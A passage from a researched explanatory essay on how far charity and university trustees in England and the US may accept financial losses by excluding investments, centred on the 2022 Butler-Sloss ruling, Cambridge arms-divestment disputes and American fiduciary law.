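Roberts (2014), the Commission's head of legal policy and litigation, wrote in *Changing attitudes to ethical investment* that Nicholls had described ethical investment in permissive terms but had envisaged cases where it was "an imperative not an option". Roberts also wrote that trustees could invest ethically if there was "no financial detriment", omitting the word "significant". Taken literally, that condition would forbid exclusions even if they reduced returns by only 0.03 percentage points a year, as Norway's have.

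### The Law Commission's test for pensions

In July 2014 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, reported on the duties of people who invest for others. Its *Fiduciary duties of investment intermediaries* summarises the conclusions, which concern pension trustees. The conclusions separate financial factors, which bear on risk and return, from non-financial ones, such as disapproval of an industry. Trustees could act on non-financial factors if they had good reason to think that the scheme's members shared the concern, and if the decision did not risk significant financial detriment.

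The Law Commission said trustees could risk a loss that was not significant if they had strong evidence of members' feelings. They could go further if the trust deed expressly allowed it, or if a member whose pension depended on investment returns had chosen a particular fund. Schemes set up by religious groups, charities or political organisations also had more room, because their members were more likely to agree. To illustrate "significant", the Law Commission cited the Church Commissioners' view that excluding 13 percent of the market was acceptable and excluding 37 percent was not. Nicholls had declined to interfere with the Commissioners' judgment, but he had not set either figure as a limit.

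Charity trustees who borrowed this pension test would have held themselves to a stricter standard than Nicholls set. The test has no exception for investments that directly conflict with a charity's purpose, because a pension scheme has no charitable purpose that a tobacco company could damage.

The Supreme Court approved the test for pension trustees in 2020, but Lord Carnwath's wording ruled out a "significant risk of financial detriment", whereas Nicholls had written of a risk of significant detriment. Read strictly, Carnwath's wording would stop trustees from accepting a near-certain loss of £1,000, and Nicholls's would stop them from accepting a small chance of losing a third of the fund.

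### Christopher McCall's opinion on fossil fuels

Christopher McCall QC, a senior trusts barrister, gave trustees the strongest advice for accepting losses. The law firm Bates Wells Braithwaite commissioned his opinion and published it in November 2015, days before the Paris climate talks. McCall argued that owning carbon-intensive companies could be "irreconcilable" with the aims of many charities, including those working on poverty and health as well as the environment. Where the conflict was clear, trustees had to divest "regardless of the financial consequences", according to Blue and Green Tomorrow's *‘Mission risk’ may drive charity investors to divest from fossil fuels*. They would need to look at the evidence and take advice to decide whether a conflict existed. Darby, reporting for Climate Home, described the advice more mildly, writing that trustees "should consider" divesting whatever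 the financial implications.

McCall read Nicholls's "should" as "must" and, at least as the press reported him, left out the remark that a significant loss was unlikely. He also argued that fossil-fuel shares might be "pregnant with material financial risk", because governments could prevent companies from burning their reserves. Both arguments help a campaign for divestment, but trustees who accepted both could sell their oil shares believing that they had a duty to sell whatever the loss and that they would probably lose nothing.

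A barrister's opinion does not bind a court or a regulator. Bates Wells said it would ask the Charity Commission to tell charities they must divest where such a conflict existed. The Commission kept the word "permits" when it revised CC14 the following year.

### The Commission's attempt to narrow the case

In March 2021 the Charity Commission published a draft of its legal reasoning that would have given many trustees much more freedom. It argued that Nicholls was considering a fund whose capital the Church Commissioners could not spend, so his principles applied only to charities with a duty to invest. Other charities could choose between spending their money and investing it. If they took proper advice and considered whether their investments were suitable and diversified, the Commission thought it arguable that the only other legal limit on them was the need to pursue their purposes.

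This went further than CC14 in accepting lower returns. A charity that could spend £1 million of its capital on cleaning up rivers could presumably give up £1 million in returns to avoid owning the polluters, if its trustees reasonably thought this served the same purpose. The Commission still distinguished a practical conflict with a charity's work from moral disapproval of a company, and it kept Nicholls's limits for charities with a duty to invest.

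In April 2021 the High Court gave the trustees of two Sainsbury family charities permission to bring their own case, because the Commission's draft guidance was arguably inconsistent with the Bishop of Oxford case. Bates Wells acted for the trustees. The Commission put its new guidance on hold, and at the hearing in March 2022 it accepted that Nicholls's principles were not limited to charities with a duty to invest.

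## The Butler-Sloss ruling of 2022 and its use since

Nicholls had found it hard to imagine a charity excluding so many investments that it lost a significant amount of money. The trustees of the two Sainsbury charities brought the High Court a case in which that might happen. Green heard it over three days in March 2022 and approved their policy on 29 April. He also set out ten principles that charity trustees in England and Wales, and their advisers, now work from. The full judgment, [2022] EWHC 974 (Ch), is on BAILII, a free online law library.

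### Two trusts and the Paris Agreement

Sarah Butler-Sloss had founded the Ashden Trust, which had about £42 million, and her brother Mark Sainsbury had founded the Mark Leonard Trust, which had about £22 million. Both founders were still trustees. The two charities shared staff and an investment manager, Cazenove Capital Management. Their deeds let them support any charitable purpose, but the trustees had chosen to concentrate on protecting the environment and helping people in need. They worked mainly through grants of nearly £1.8 million a year at Ashden and just under £1.5 million at Mark Leonard.

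Both trusts had excluded fossil-fuel companies since 2015, keeping only single shares in them so that they could press for greener policies at shareholder meetings. The case therefore concerned the rest of their investments, many of which the trustees thought still conflicted with the trusts' purposes. In April 2020 the trustees drafted a policy to align the whole remaining portfolio with the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty whose parties aim to keep global warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. The treaty binds states, not charities, but the trustees used its goals to decide which investments conflicted with their work.

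Under the draft, the portfolio's greenhouse-gas emissions, relative to its size, had to start at no more than half those of the market and fall by at least 7 percent a year. The trustees would hold no direct investments in tobacco, weapons or fossil fuels. They would avoid cement, steel, paper and mining companies that lacked a plan to cut emissions in line with the treaty, and producers of beef, soya and palm oil that contributed to deforestation. They would also avoid companies with ESG ratings in the bottom half, unless the manager could make a strong case for one. Finally, they would avoid funds with any exposure to fossil-fuel extraction, which ruled out most ordinary index trackers.

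### What the trustees knew about the cost

Cazenove estimated that the policy excluded about 20.1 percent of the investments otherwise open to the trusts. The trustees expected the true figure to be much higher once companies reported the emissions of their suppliers and customers, which few then had to do. Ben Jaffey QC, for the Charity Commission, told the court that the policy excluded over half of listed companies because of the rule on ESG ratings. Green did not reconcile the two figures. The exception for companies the manager could defend may explain some of the gap.

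The gap matters because of the cost of lost diversification. On the assumptions used earlier for a single industry, excluding a fifth of the market would cost about 0.18 percentage points a year, and excluding half would cost about 1 point. Cazenove managed some 85 percent of Ashden's money, about £36 million, so the annual cost to Ashden would be about £63,000 in the first case and £360,000 in the second. The larger sum is a fifth of what the trust gave away in a year. The returns of a large, mixed group of companies differ less from the rest of the market's than those of one industry do, so both figures are probably too high, but they show why a regulator would want an estimate.

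The trustees asked Cazenove to earn 4 percentage points a year more than inflation, after fees, over rolling five-year periods, although elsewhere the policy gave the overall objective as inflation plus 5. Cazenove accepted the target but did not forecast what the new portfolio would earn. It then offered three versions of the portfolio. The trustees preferred the one with the most money in green funds, although Cazenove had explained that it had the highest costs and volatility. That choice is better evidence that the trustees were willing to pay for their purpose than anything they said about the policy as a whole.

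In her witness statement, Butler-Sloss said the trustees could not "precisely ascertain" how far the policy would narrow their choice of investments or raise the risk of a loss. She acknowledged a risk of loss in the short term, but thought the trust was more likely to reach its target and avoid lower returns over longer periods.

### What the Commission and the Attorney General objected to

The defendants were the Commission and the Attorney General, who represents the public interest in charities. Both wanted the judge to clarify the law, but they argued that he could not yet approve these policies. They accepted that the trustees had carefully studied the conflict with their purposes. But they argued that the trustees had either not weighed that conflict against the likely financial loss or not explained, in the minutes or the evidence, how they had done so.

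William Henderson, for the Attorney General, added that Ashden's trustees had never formally adopted the policy, so the court had no decision to approve. Jaffey added that there was no evidence the trustees had considered other strategies, such as keeping the shares and using their votes to change the companies.

The trustees had no figure for the financial cost of excluding directly conflicting investments because they had prepared for the possibility that Nicholls had banned such investments altogether. Under a ban, the cost would not have mattered, and the trustees would have needed only a workable definition of a conflict, which they could take from the Paris goals. By the time of the hearing, everyone agreed that the law ought to leave trustees a choice, which made the cost very important.

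Green still found the evidence sufficient. He said the trustees would have been well advised to record their reasons, but he thought they had plainly considered the financial effect. Their policy set a target for returns that Cazenove considered attainable, and the Commission's own evidence suggested that the target was in line with the returns published by large charities such as the Church Commissioners and the Wellcome Trust. Nobody could give exact figures when markets and emissions data kept changing. Green dismissed the point about Ashden's formal approval as semantic, and he thought the trustees could reasonably conclude that only a dramatic shift in investment would do any good.

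The court's finding on cost was generous to the trustees, because a fund can meet a target of inflation plus 4 percent and still earn a percentage point a year less than it would have without its exclusions. The defendants were right that the court had no estimate of that difference.

### A choice, not a ban

Green decided that trustees have discretion even when an investment directly conflicts with their charity's purpose. He drew support from Nicholls's refusal of the bishop's second declaration. Nicholls had also made maximum return the starting point, and Green could not see why trustees should have to ignore returns completely once there was a conflict. He reasoned that a ban on conflicting investments would put trustees in breach of their duty if they failed to spot one, even when nobody had published the data they needed. And since a charity has no beneficiaries who could consent to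 a conflict, he preferred to leave the matter to the trustees' judgment.

Green read Nicholls's phrase "should not so invest" as "something slightly less than 'must'". He thought a direct conflict between an investment and the charity's purposes was likely to be the most significant factor, and that trustees should avoid one if possible. He added that if Nicholls had meant to ban such investments, later judges should not follow him.

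The ruling superseded Christopher McCall's 2015 advice that trustees facing a clear conflict had to divest whatever the financial cost. It also weakened Nicholls's remark in the Bishop of Oxford case about accepting significant financial detriment, the part of that case most useful to a board considering a large loss. Green took Nicholls to be explaining that such a loss would hardly ever arise, so a board can no longer rely on the remark alone to justify one.

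Green's refusal to treat "significant financial detriment" as a threshold helped trustees. Jaffey had proposed that trustees work through Nicholls's categories in reverse, asking first whether a policy risked a significant loss and, if it did, leaving moral considerations out. Green saw "a certain neatness" in this but did not think Nicholls had meant it, and he warned against reading Nicholls's phrases as if they came from a statute. English law therefore sets no maximum percentage of its budget that a charity may lose, or of the market that it may exclude from its investments.

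### The ten principles

Paragraph 78 of the judgment contains Green's summary of the law. In plain words:

1. Trustees get their power to invest from the charity's governing documents and from the Trustee Act 2000.
2. Their overriding duty is to further the charity's purposes, and they must use the power to invest for that.
3. They normally do so by seeking the best return at a suitable level of risk, after taking advice and considering whether the investments are suitable and diversified.
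4. Social investments, which are meant to do some of the charity's work as well as earn money, come under separate powers.
5. Trustees cannot make an investment that the governing documents forbid.
6. If they reasonably believe that an investment may conflict with the charity's purposes, they can choose whether to exclude it. They must weigh how likely and how serious the conflict is against how likely and how serious the financial effect of excluding it would be.
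7. When they work out the financial effect, they can count the risk of losing donors or damaging the charity's reputation.
8. They need to be careful about decisions on purely moral grounds, because the charity's supporters and beneficiaries may legitimately disagree.
9. They must act honestly, responsibly and with reasonable care and skill, and use good judgment when the balance is difficult.
10. If they weigh everything properly and adopt a reasonable and proportionate policy, they have done their duty, even if a court or other trustees would have decided differently.

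The sixth principle is the most important. It requires trustees to weigh the likelihood and seriousness of a conflict with the charity's purposes against the likelihood and seriousness of a financial loss. On either side, low likelihood can offset high seriousness, and vice versa. A lung charity can be certain that tobacco harms its purpose, whereas a homelessness charity that wanted to divest from the same companies would have to argue that smoking worsens poverty, and so could justify only a smaller loss.

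The eighth principle is milder than Nicholls's rule against making moral statements at the charity's expense, since Green only advised caution. He came closest to setting a limit on losses with the word "proportionate" in the tenth principle. Trustees who gave up a third of their income over a trivial conflict would presumably fail that test.

### What the court's blessing covers

A blessing is a court's advance approval of an unusually weighty decision by trustees. The court checks that the trustees have the power to do what they propose, are acting honestly, and have considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. It also checks that a reasonable body of trustees could have reached the same conclusion. The decision remains the trustees' own, and the court does not ask whether it would have decided the same way. According to a 2013 Guernsey appeal judgment that Green quoted, a blessing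 protects the trustees against later challenges by people with an interest in the trust, and entitles the trustees to meet the financial consequences of the decision from the trust's assets.

The trustees originally asked for ten declarations. Their barrister, Edward Cumming QC, dropped four during the hearing and eventually accepted that he needed only one. Green granted that one, declaring that the trustees were permitted to adopt the policy and that doing so would discharge their duties when investing. He called the remaining declarations "unnecessary and inappropriate" because they would have required him to certify each step towards the decision, including the trustees' reliance on a particular report by the UN's climate panel.

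One declaration the judge refused would have stated that the trustees were not making "impermissible moral statements". He did not think the court was in a position to decide that. A later board can therefore cite the case as a finding that these trustees had sufficient reasons for their climate exclusions without relying on moral judgment, but not as a finding that such exclusions are free of it.

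The declaration covers only the trustees of the two charities, although the Climate Litigation Database, in *Butler-Sloss & Others v The Charity Commission for England And Wales*, describes it as permitting charity trustees in general to align investments with their purposes. Other boards can rely on the ten principles, but they have no court approval of their own, and few are likely to pay to seek it. The Commission expressed concern at how much the two trusts had spent on the litigation.

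Trustees who act without a court's blessing face limited risk of personal liability. The Charity Commission advises that a court is unlikely to hold an honest and reasonably competent trustee liable for a loss. It cites a case from 2000 in which the judge said that nobody should sue trustees who had acted honestly and without pay unless the claim looked "pretty copper bottomed".

### How far the case supports a certain and large loss

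The trustees clearly met the requirement to acknowledge the loss, one of the four conditions for a knowingly accepted cost. Butler-Sloss described the risk in her evidence, and the judge repeated it in a public judgment.

It is less clear whether the trustees expected a loss. Green wrote that they recognised there "will be a financial detriment in the short term", while Butler-Sloss wrote only of a risk. The trustees hoped that the policy would have no material effect in the long term. ICLR, which publishes the official law reports, uses stronger wording than either in its summary in *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission for England and Wales*, describing the policy as "likely to cause charities financial detriment". A board would overstate the evidence if it quoted this line as proof that a court had approved a probable lasting loss.

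The trustees adopted the policy mostly because of the charities' purposes, but they also believed that low-carbon investments could raise returns. Fry (2023), in *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, points out that the two deeds allowed any charitable purpose, so the excluded companies arguably conflicted with the charities' activities rather than their purposes. Trustees with such general purposes could in theory remove the conflict by switching their grants from forests to opera. Fry also questions whether anyone can rule out that the trustees were moved at least partly by a moral duty to limit climate change.

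The trustees did not meet the condition that their decision survive a material loss. Nobody knew how large the loss would be. When Green gave judgment, the trusts were still running their portfolios under the 2015 policy, so the trustees had not yet lost anything or had to decide whether to accept further losses.

The facts of the case support a board that accepts an uncertain and probably modest loss. A board accepting a certain and large loss would have to rely on the principles, which leave room for such a decision. The sixth requires trustees to weigh how serious the financial effect is, which would be pointless if a serious effect always ruled a policy out. The tenth requires a court to respect a reasonable decision even if it would have decided differently.

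If the invented river charity described earlier, which gave up about a twelfth of its budget, were English, a court would be unlikely to call its trustees' decision unreasonable, though neither Green nor Nicholls decided such a case. The conflict and the loss are both serious and almost certain. Unlike the Sainsbury trustees, the charity's trustees have an estimate and a record of their reasons. If they gave up half the budget, they would have to show that the exclusion did more for rivers than half their cleaning work, which would be very hard for a charity that owns a tiny fraction of a mining company.

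The precise estimate proves that the trustees considered the cost, but it also gives critics a number to attack. The Sainsbury trustees may have had an easier time in court because their loss was uncertain.

### The Commission's new guidance

In its first response, in November 2022, the Charity Commission called the judgment a welcome clarification that did not "fundamentally alter" existing principles. It told trustees they could keep using the old edition of CC14 and stressed that no charity had to exclude any investments. The trustees' solicitors, Bates Wells, gave the ruling more weight, telling charities in *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* that the judge's principles applied to them straight away.

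The rewritten guidance came out on 1 August 2023. The Charity Commission dropped its list of three reasons that the law "permits", and with it the phrase about no significant financial detriment. Trustees can now choose from several approaches or combine them:

- seek only the best financial return at an acceptable level of risk
- avoid investments that conflict with the charity's purposes, as when a health charity avoids companies that mainly produce tobacco, alcohol or highly processed food
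- avoid investments that could cost the charity support or harm its reputation
- choose or avoid companies because of their environmental, social or governance practices
- keep the shares and use the votes that come with them

Where an investment could conflict with the charity's purposes, the guidance asks trustees to carry out the balancing exercise in Green's sixth principle, but it gives no figure for an acceptable loss. Trustees should record their decisions and how they reached them, a step the Sainsbury trustees had neglected, and must not let personal opinions or motives affect the outcome. The Charity Commission's *Guidance on investments refreshed to help improve clarity and boost trustee confidence* (2023) reported that 70 percent of people who tested a draft found it easy to read and around 85 percent were confident about what to do next.

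In the legal paper published alongside the guidance, the Charity Commission thinks that the same duties probably apply to charities of every legal form, although Green was dealing with trusts in the strict sense. A university or a charitable company can therefore use the ruling with some confidence. The Commission regards Green's remark that trustees should avoid a direct conflict if possible as general guidance at most, not as a rule about how much weight a conflict must carry. A board that wants to accept a loss can still give the conflict great weight, but it has to supply its own reasons.

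Fry welcomed the wider discretion, especially the freedom to act on conflicts less obvious than a cancer charity's tobacco shares. Her main criticism was that Green kept maximum return as the starting point, which reinforces the mistaken belief that any non-financial consideration must cost money. Trustees have always had to weigh returns against risk, including long-term risk. Her criticism is fair for policies that may well pay for themselves. But when trustees do expect a loss, the starting point is useful because it makes clear what they have to justify.

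She also thought the judge had left unclear how close the link between an investment and a charity's purpose has to be. That has since become the difficult question for universities, whose purpose is education and whose students have been asking them to sell shares in arms companies.

### Arms shares and legal warnings at Cambridge

Trinity College, Cambridge's richest college, received a legal notice on 28 February 2024 from the International Centre of Justice for Palestinians, a British rights group. According to Varsity's *Trinity issued legal notice over potential ‘complicity’ in Israeli ‘war crimes’*, the notice followed a freedom-of-information request which revealed that the college had £61,735 in Elbit Systems, Israel's largest arms company. The holding was about 0.003 percent of Trinity's endowment, which was worth £2 billion in 2022. If the college had sold the shares and they had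 then doubled in value while their replacements stayed flat, it would have missed a gain of about £62,000.

The notice alleged potential complicity in war crimes rather than relying on the balancing exercise in Butler-Sloss. If an investment is criminal, trustees must sell it whatever it earns. The allegation faces a serious obstacle in English law. A working group that advised the University of Cambridge on arms investments considered evidence from the group behind the notice. It concluded in the university's *Final Report* that owning shares in a company does not by itself show that the owner assisted or encouraged the making of illegal weapons. A prosecutor would also have to prove intention.

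Varsity's *Trinity reportedly votes to divest from arms companies* relays a claim by the news site Middle East Eye, based on three unnamed sources close to the student union, that the college council voted in March 2024 to divest from arms companies but chose not to announce it. Middle East Eye later reported on a student letter that still called on Trinity to divest immediately. Even if the council did vote to divest, the decision cannot serve as a precedent because the college has neither announced nor explained it.

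In May 2025 the governing body of King's College, Cambridge, agreed to stop investing in arms companies by the end of the year. The college had £2.2 million invested in them, according to Jibril (2025), in *King's College Cambridge to divest from the arms industry*. *Cambridge college cuts ties with arms firms after Gaza protests* (Wood, Armstrong and Freedland, 2025) reports that the college made the decision to align its investments with "the values of our community" and to respond to the occupation of Ukraine and of Palestinian territories. The college had taken advice from outside experts.

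Those reasons do not fit the ten principles well. A community's values are not a charity's purpose, and war is a question on which supporters can legitimately differ. King's would have a stronger case if it could show that the shares were damaging its reputation among students and donors, or that the expected cost of divesting was negligible. A negligible cost is plausible, though the public statements contain no estimate.

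The college then received a warning from the opposite side. Its new policy excluded companies involved in activities that are generally recognised as illegal or that contravene global norms, "such as occupation". In *Chickens Come Home to Roost at King's College Cambridge*, UK Lawyers for Israel points out that many major companies, including the telecoms firm Orange, have operated in Western Sahara or Northern Cyprus, and argues that King's must sell those too. The group presumably wanted to make the policy look selective or unworkable. But a rule that covers every occupied territory also excludes much more of the market than a rule about weapons, and the college would have to weigh the larger financial cost.

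### The university's own fund

The university's endowment is a harder case because it is much larger and belongs to many institutions. By June 2026 the Cambridge University Endowment Fund had 25 investors, including 18 colleges. It invests through outside managers, and a separate trustee body oversees it. The working group found that the university paid for over 800 projects from the fund. During the group's work, the university needed to cut its spending by 5 percent.

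The University of Cambridge group, chaired by a professor of private law, began by distinguishing the university's mission, to contribute to society through education and research, from its charitable purpose, which it defined as advancing education "at or in connection with the University of Cambridge". It declined to copy the Church Commissioners' exclusions on arms, because the Church bases them on a distinctly Christian ethic.

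That definition makes a direct conflict difficult to establish. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Report of Discussion* (2026) records a debate on 14 July 2026 in which K. C. Estefan, a lecturer in film studies, argued that a university could not justify investing in weapons that destroy schools and universities. This would be a strong argument under Green's sixth principle if the purpose were education everywhere, but for a purpose limited to education at Cambridge it is closer to a moral objection. Others raised moral objections to Estefan's view. Sir Christopher Greenwood, an international lawyer and the Master of Magdalene College, replied that refusing to have anything to do with defence while relying on it meant leaving the dirty work to others.

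The debate concerned a motion to rewrite the trustee body's rules. Cambridge's constitution lets members of the university's governing body, the Regent House, propose such changes, and 155 of them had signed this one. The student president, who drafted the motion with a law professor, explained in the Cambridge Students' Union's *Graces and Divestment* that it would place a "binding duty" on those responsible for the university's investments to divest progressively from arms companies. The motion also covered fossil fuels, and its target for both was zero exposure.

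In June the Cambridge University Council refused to put the motion to a vote. It argued that the motion would bind the trustee body regardless of what it judged best for the fund's investors, and that trustees could not lawfully act against their own judgment. The Council's argument is consistent with Butler-Sloss, where the court left the decision to trustees who weigh the conflict against the financial cost. It also recalls the Edinburgh case over South Africa, in which councillors erred by applying a policy they had already settled on.

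The student president, Matthew Copeman, replied in the July debate that the university was the fund's trustee, so it could lawfully decide to divest if any of its bodies carried out the balancing exercise. He also said that the working group had reached the same view, and that a risk of lower returns did not by itself make a decision a breach of trust. He seems to be right on the general law, but the motion's weakness was that it fixed the result before anyone had estimated the cost or consulted the other investors.

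By then the two sides had moved closer. The trustee body had agreed to a reporting threshold of 0 percent, so any exposure to companies that mainly make conventional weapons would be reported to it. Copeman called this a hugely important first step, but it did not oblige anyone to sell the holdings. Jaffa (2026), in *Cambridge vows to continue investing in IDF-linked firms*, reports that the body's chair, Mark Lewissohn, said in July that the fund would keep its defence investments and probably increase them, because governments were spending more on defence and the sector's share of the world market was likely to grow.

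The fund held about £85 million in defence companies, a little under 2 percent of its £4.6 billion. If those companies beat the rest of the portfolio by 3 percentage points a year, excluding them would cost about £2.6 million a year, compared with the roughly £184 million the fund would pay out at its usual rate of 4 percent. Having to leave some of its outside managers would probably cost more, and could cost far more, because the fund chose them carefully and has returned 8.3 percent a year over a decade through them. Cambridge has published no estimate of either cost alongside these decisions.

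The discretion Green described also allows a university to drop an exclusion. In 2026, according to Morning Star's *University of Birmingham condemned for watering down ethical ban* (2026), Birmingham replaced its rules against investing in arms, tobacco and alcohol with principles that require it to consider environmental, social and governance factors only where they are "financially material". The president of its student guild called this a devastating message. Charity law required Birmingham only to show that it had decided properly, the same test the Sainsbury trustees had to meet when they adopted their exclusions.

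## American fiduciary law and the advice given to boards

No American court has clarified the law for charity trustees as Green did in England in 2022, so lawyers who advise American boards on divestment rely on statutes and the Restatements. The Restatements give the American Law Institute's view of the law; the Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff acknowledge that on some points they can only predict what a court would decide, and they consider that uncertainty itself a risk for trustees.

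On their account, a divestment must satisfy both the duty of loyalty, which governs the trustees' reasons, and the duty of prudence, which governs the effect on the portfolio. English trustees weigh purpose against cost in a single judgment, but an American board that sells for a reason outside its charity's purpose may already be in breach, however little the sale costs.

### Loyalty and prudence

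The duty of loyalty is stricter for some funds than for others. If a university is a corporation, corporate law governs its unrestricted funds. Its directors must act in the corporation's best interest, but a mixed motive is not in itself a breach of duty, and they can defend a divestment by showing that it cost very little.

When a donor gives money for a particular use, such as a chair in astronomy, the university holds the gift as trustee of a separate charitable trust. Trust law requires the university to act solely for the purpose of that gift. If a court finds any other motive, it makes no further inquiry, so the trustees cannot defend themselves by showing that they acted in good faith or that the fund lost nothing.

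The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a 2006 model law that nearly every state has enacted, sets the standard of prudence for charities formed as corporations. The older Uniform Prudent Investor Act sets an almost identical standard for trusts. Both require trustees to choose an overall strategy that suits the fund, diversify except in unusual circumstances, and pay only reasonable costs. Trustees must also record important decisions, and a court can resolve doubts against those who kept no records. Campaigners have cited the same duties to argue against holding fossil-fuel shares, in complaints to state attorneys general.

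UPMIFA lets trustees consider an asset's "special relationship or special value" to the charity's purposes. This is the statute's best wording for a charity that wants to accept a lower return for its purpose, but the clause sets no weight for this factor against return or diversification. UPMIFA also leaves the duty of loyalty as strict as before, because the drafters left that duty to corporate law and trust law, which have their own versions of it.

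### The expenditure test

Comment c to section 90 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts goes further, allowing a charity's trustees to take social considerations into account to the extent that the charity's purposes "would justify an expenditure of trust funds for the social issue or cause", or when an investment decision advances one of the charity's own activities. Under the first condition, a charity that could properly have spent money on a cause may be able to give up the same amount in returns.

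Suppose an environmental group has $100 million, 4 percent of it in oil shares. If oil beats the rest of the portfolio by 3 percentage points a year, excluding it costs $120,000 a year. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found that one of Fidelity's screened index funds charged 9.5 basis points more than its total-market fund, so moving the whole $100 million into a similar screened fund would add $95,000. Together these come to $215,000 a year, a little over 4 percent of the group's budget if it spends 4.9 percent of the fund annually. The exclusion passes because the group could clearly have spent $215,000 on a campaign against oil drilling.

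Passing the test shows only that the cause falls within the charity's purposes. The trustees still have to find that losing $215,000 a year is reasonable compared with what else the money could buy. Selling the shares will not affect the oil companies, because American university endowments hold about $1 trillion in total, while investors trade more than $500 billion of American shares every day.

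Schanzenbach and Sitkoff nonetheless predict that a court would let the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation, sell its fossil-fuel shares, because not owning them expresses the club's purpose. They think even "a significant diversification cost" could be reasonable. Two of the strictest writers on the subject thus accept that a charity may knowingly lose money for its purpose. They object only to extreme cases, such as the ten-holding portfolio described earlier.

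The university in the earlier example, which has $1 billion and excludes oil at a cost of $600,000 a year, would probably fail this test. Its purpose is education and research, so it could not normally give $600,000 a year to a campaign against oil. Princeton's rules, for example, allow only token gifts to other charities, such as $500 to a scholarly charity, unless a senior officer approves.

A supporter of divestment might argue that climate change falls within the university's purpose because the university could spend the $600,000 on a centre for climate research. But the centre would serve that purpose by producing research, which selling oil shares does not do. The answer might differ at Oberlin College, which describes itself as committed to a "sustainable and just society", though a court would look at the founding documents before a mission statement.

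Harvard's conduct suggests that the boundary is less firm than this. In 1979 its president, Derek Bok, wrote that giving a significant amount of Harvard's money to outside causes, such as human rights organisations, would be an abuse of trust. This is the expenditure test in other words. By the mid-1980s Harvard had allocated $1 million over three years to work against apartheid. *Rewriting the Gospel According to Bok*, by the student columnist Hilzen, pointed out that the fund's planned uses included lobbying for federal sanctions and helping to defend South Africans whose human rights had been violated. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff believe that a university probably could not have spent money directly against apartheid. Harvard evidently thought it could spend some, and if that was proper, the expenditure test would have let it forgo a similar sum in returns.

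### Many gifts in one pool

University trustees face a further difficulty because they invest donors' gifts together. In a survey of 658 institutions that Schanzenbach and Sitkoff cite, restricted gifts made up 71 percent of endowments on average, and at Harvard the share is about 80 percent. Each restricted gift is a trust with its own purpose and has a share of the whole pool. To justify an exclusion on the basis of charitable purpose, Harvard would have to show that the exclusion was consistent with more than 14,000 separate purposes. Placating student protesters, for example, does little for a gift that funds pancreatic cancer research. Harvard could invest its unrestricted money separately and exclude oil only there, but it would lose some of the savings from pooling.

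This argument is strong against a costly exclusion, but its force against an inexpensive one depends on the rule that a court makes no further inquiry. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff accept that the rule would then forbid even an exclusion that cost nothing. The Illinois judgment they quote for it concerned a trustee's own dealings with trust property, where the temptation to profit is obvious, whereas trustees who exclude oil gain nothing themselves. But the Restatement forbids a trustee to act on any motive other than the trust's purposes, which is broad enough to cover unselfish motives. In practice the sums are small. If the whole pool loses 0.06 percentage points a year, a $10 million cancer fund loses $6,000 a year, and its donor would have to consider that loss worth a lawsuit.

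Schanzenbach and Sitkoff see one way a charity could refuse an investment despite the 14,000 purposes. Courts have sometimes let charities ignore discriminatory terms in old gifts because discrimination is contrary to the public benefit every charity must provide. Amherst College kept a bequest meant only for Protestant, Gentile boys born in America and dropped the restriction. Rice University admitted nonwhite students against the terms of its founding trust. By analogy, they argue, any charity could refuse to invest in something as abhorrent as apartheid or genocide, provided that government action, and not just campus opinion, had established a clear public policy against it. The cases are few, and none was about investments.

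### Spending decisions and investment decisions

American law gives trustees much more freedom in running a charity than in investing its money. When a board makes a decision about its programme, such as opening a department or setting tuition, courts generally apply the business judgment rule. A judge will let the decision stand if the board followed a rational process and the result had some rational basis. Universities make such decisions constantly, and judges could not sensibly review each one.

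A university board faces almost no risk under fiduciary law whether it opens a climate research centre for $600,000 a year or refuses to. A board that gives up $600,000 a year by excluding oil from its investments has to justify the amount. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think the looser standard that applies to the research centre would also let a university cut academic ties with an industry or a country, or turn down a donation, although anti-discrimination law might still prevent it.

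The investment rules do not apply to programme assets. UPMIFA classifies an asset by the charity's primary reason for holding it, and the Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations (2021) acknowledges that this reason can be hard to determine.

Yale's endowment managers, for example, worked with local firms to develop a wind farm, which the endowment later transferred to the university. Yale's facilities office took over maintenance, and the university counted the wind farm towards its target for cutting emissions. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff warn that a board might relabel an investment in this way to get the looser standard, though they found no sign of it in the divestments they studied. A university's oil shares are clearly investments, but the label is more debatable for shares that give a charity control of a company, as the OpenAI Foundation's do.

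### Where the lawyers disagree

John Langbein and Richard Posner's *Social Investing and the Law of Trusts* (1980) is the founding text of the strict view. They accepted that a pension fund might invest for social ends if its members could opt out. University endowments have no individual beneficiaries whose rights get in the way, but Langbein and Posner thought that trustees who let non-economic aims shape a portfolio faced other legal and practical hazards. Langbein had taken a harder position by 1985, when he published *Social Investing of Pension Funds and University Endowments: Unprincipled, Futile, and Illegal*. He later served as reporter, or lead drafter, for the Uniform Prudent Investor Act.

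Schanzenbach and Sitkoff have updated the argument against divestment to account for endowments' use of outside managers, and conclude that even a trivial university divestment would now probably be a breach of fiduciary duty. In *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment* (2026), they add that divestments fail a cost-benefit test because they rarely achieve their social aim. Every university investment committee report they reviewed had found that the proposed sale would have no effect or might do harm.

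That is the hardest point for supporters of divestment to answer, since almost any other use of $600,000 would do more about climate change. But it is weaker for a charity whose purpose includes staying out of an industry, as the two professors concede in their Sierra Club example.

Three lawyers, Thomas Troyer, Walter Slocombe and Robert Boisture, argued in the *Georgetown Law Journal* in 1985 that the strict view failed to account for how divestment might advance a charity's own purposes. Multinational Monitor's *Divestment In Brief* (1986) recommended their analysis to activists whose boards kept citing "legal obstacles". The law firm Covington & Burling (2014), advising on fossil-fuel divestment, cited the article when explaining that a board's duties depend on the kind of organisation it runs. The 1985 argument works best for a grant-making foundation with broad purposes. If such a foundation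 can pay to defend political prisoners, the expenditure test lets it bear some cost to avoid investing in companies that supply their jailers. A university can use the argument only if it can show a similar link between divestment and its own purposes.

Susan Gary, a law professor at the University of Oregon, has argued that the benefits to a charity's mission may outweigh a reduced return, which is the clearest statement that trustees can accept a loss. In *Harvard’s decision to ditch fossil fuel holdings reflects a shift*, she was intrigued that Harvard's president had connected slowing climate change with the university's mission in 2021, and she expected other universities to follow. But a president's letter does not broaden the purposes in a university's charter, and Harvard's 14,000 funds would still have their own purposes.

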